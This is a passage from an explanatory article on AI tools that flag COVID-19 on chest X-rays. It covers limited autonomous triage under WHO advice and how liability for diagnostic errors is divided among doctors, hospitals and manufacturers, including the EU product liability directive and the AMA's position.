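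A limited form of autonomy is easier to defend, in which software sends flagged patients to a single room until a viral test comes back, without waiting for a radiologist, and a doctor still examines every patient. Following WHO's advice not to place suspected cases with confirmed ones would protect uninfected patients from the worst effect of a false detection. The hospital would also have to avoid treating a negative AI result as clearance, because in WHO's pooled data even a negative X-ray leaves too high a chance of infection to put a patient with suspicious symptoms in a shared room.

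### Who is liable for an error

Suppose a patient has heart failure, but a tool labels it as COVID-19, the doctor accepts the result, and the patient's condition worsens before anyone treats the heart. Legal systems differ, but the patient could have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer.

A court would generally ask whether the doctor gave the care a reasonable colleague would have given, and clinical guidance is useful evidence of what that care is. A doctor who stopped looking for other causes because of an AI result, without ordering the viral test that the ACR calls for, would find the decision hard to defend. Overruling a correct AI result could also lead to a claim, but a doctor who had recorded sound reasons would be in a better position.

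The hospital may be responsible if it used the tool outside its intended purpose, gave staff no training or never tested the tool on local patients. For example, if the hospital let a triage tool remove X-rays from the reading queue, the manufacturer could reply that it sold the tool for something else.

Claims against manufacturers should become easier in the EU. A new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier ones remain under the old rules. An injured patient normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

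The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability when those systems fail and insure against it. Adding a human reviewer can move some of that liability to the reviewer, even one who has two minutes per image and no access to the patient's history. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to require human review, whether or not it corrects many errors.

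It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party could have noticed. A radiologist with last year's X-ray on the screen can reasonably be expected to recognise an old scar that the tool has mistaken for COVID-19. If the model has learned a shortcut that is visible only across hundreds of patients, the responsibility lies with the manufacturer that trained it and the hospital that could have tested it.
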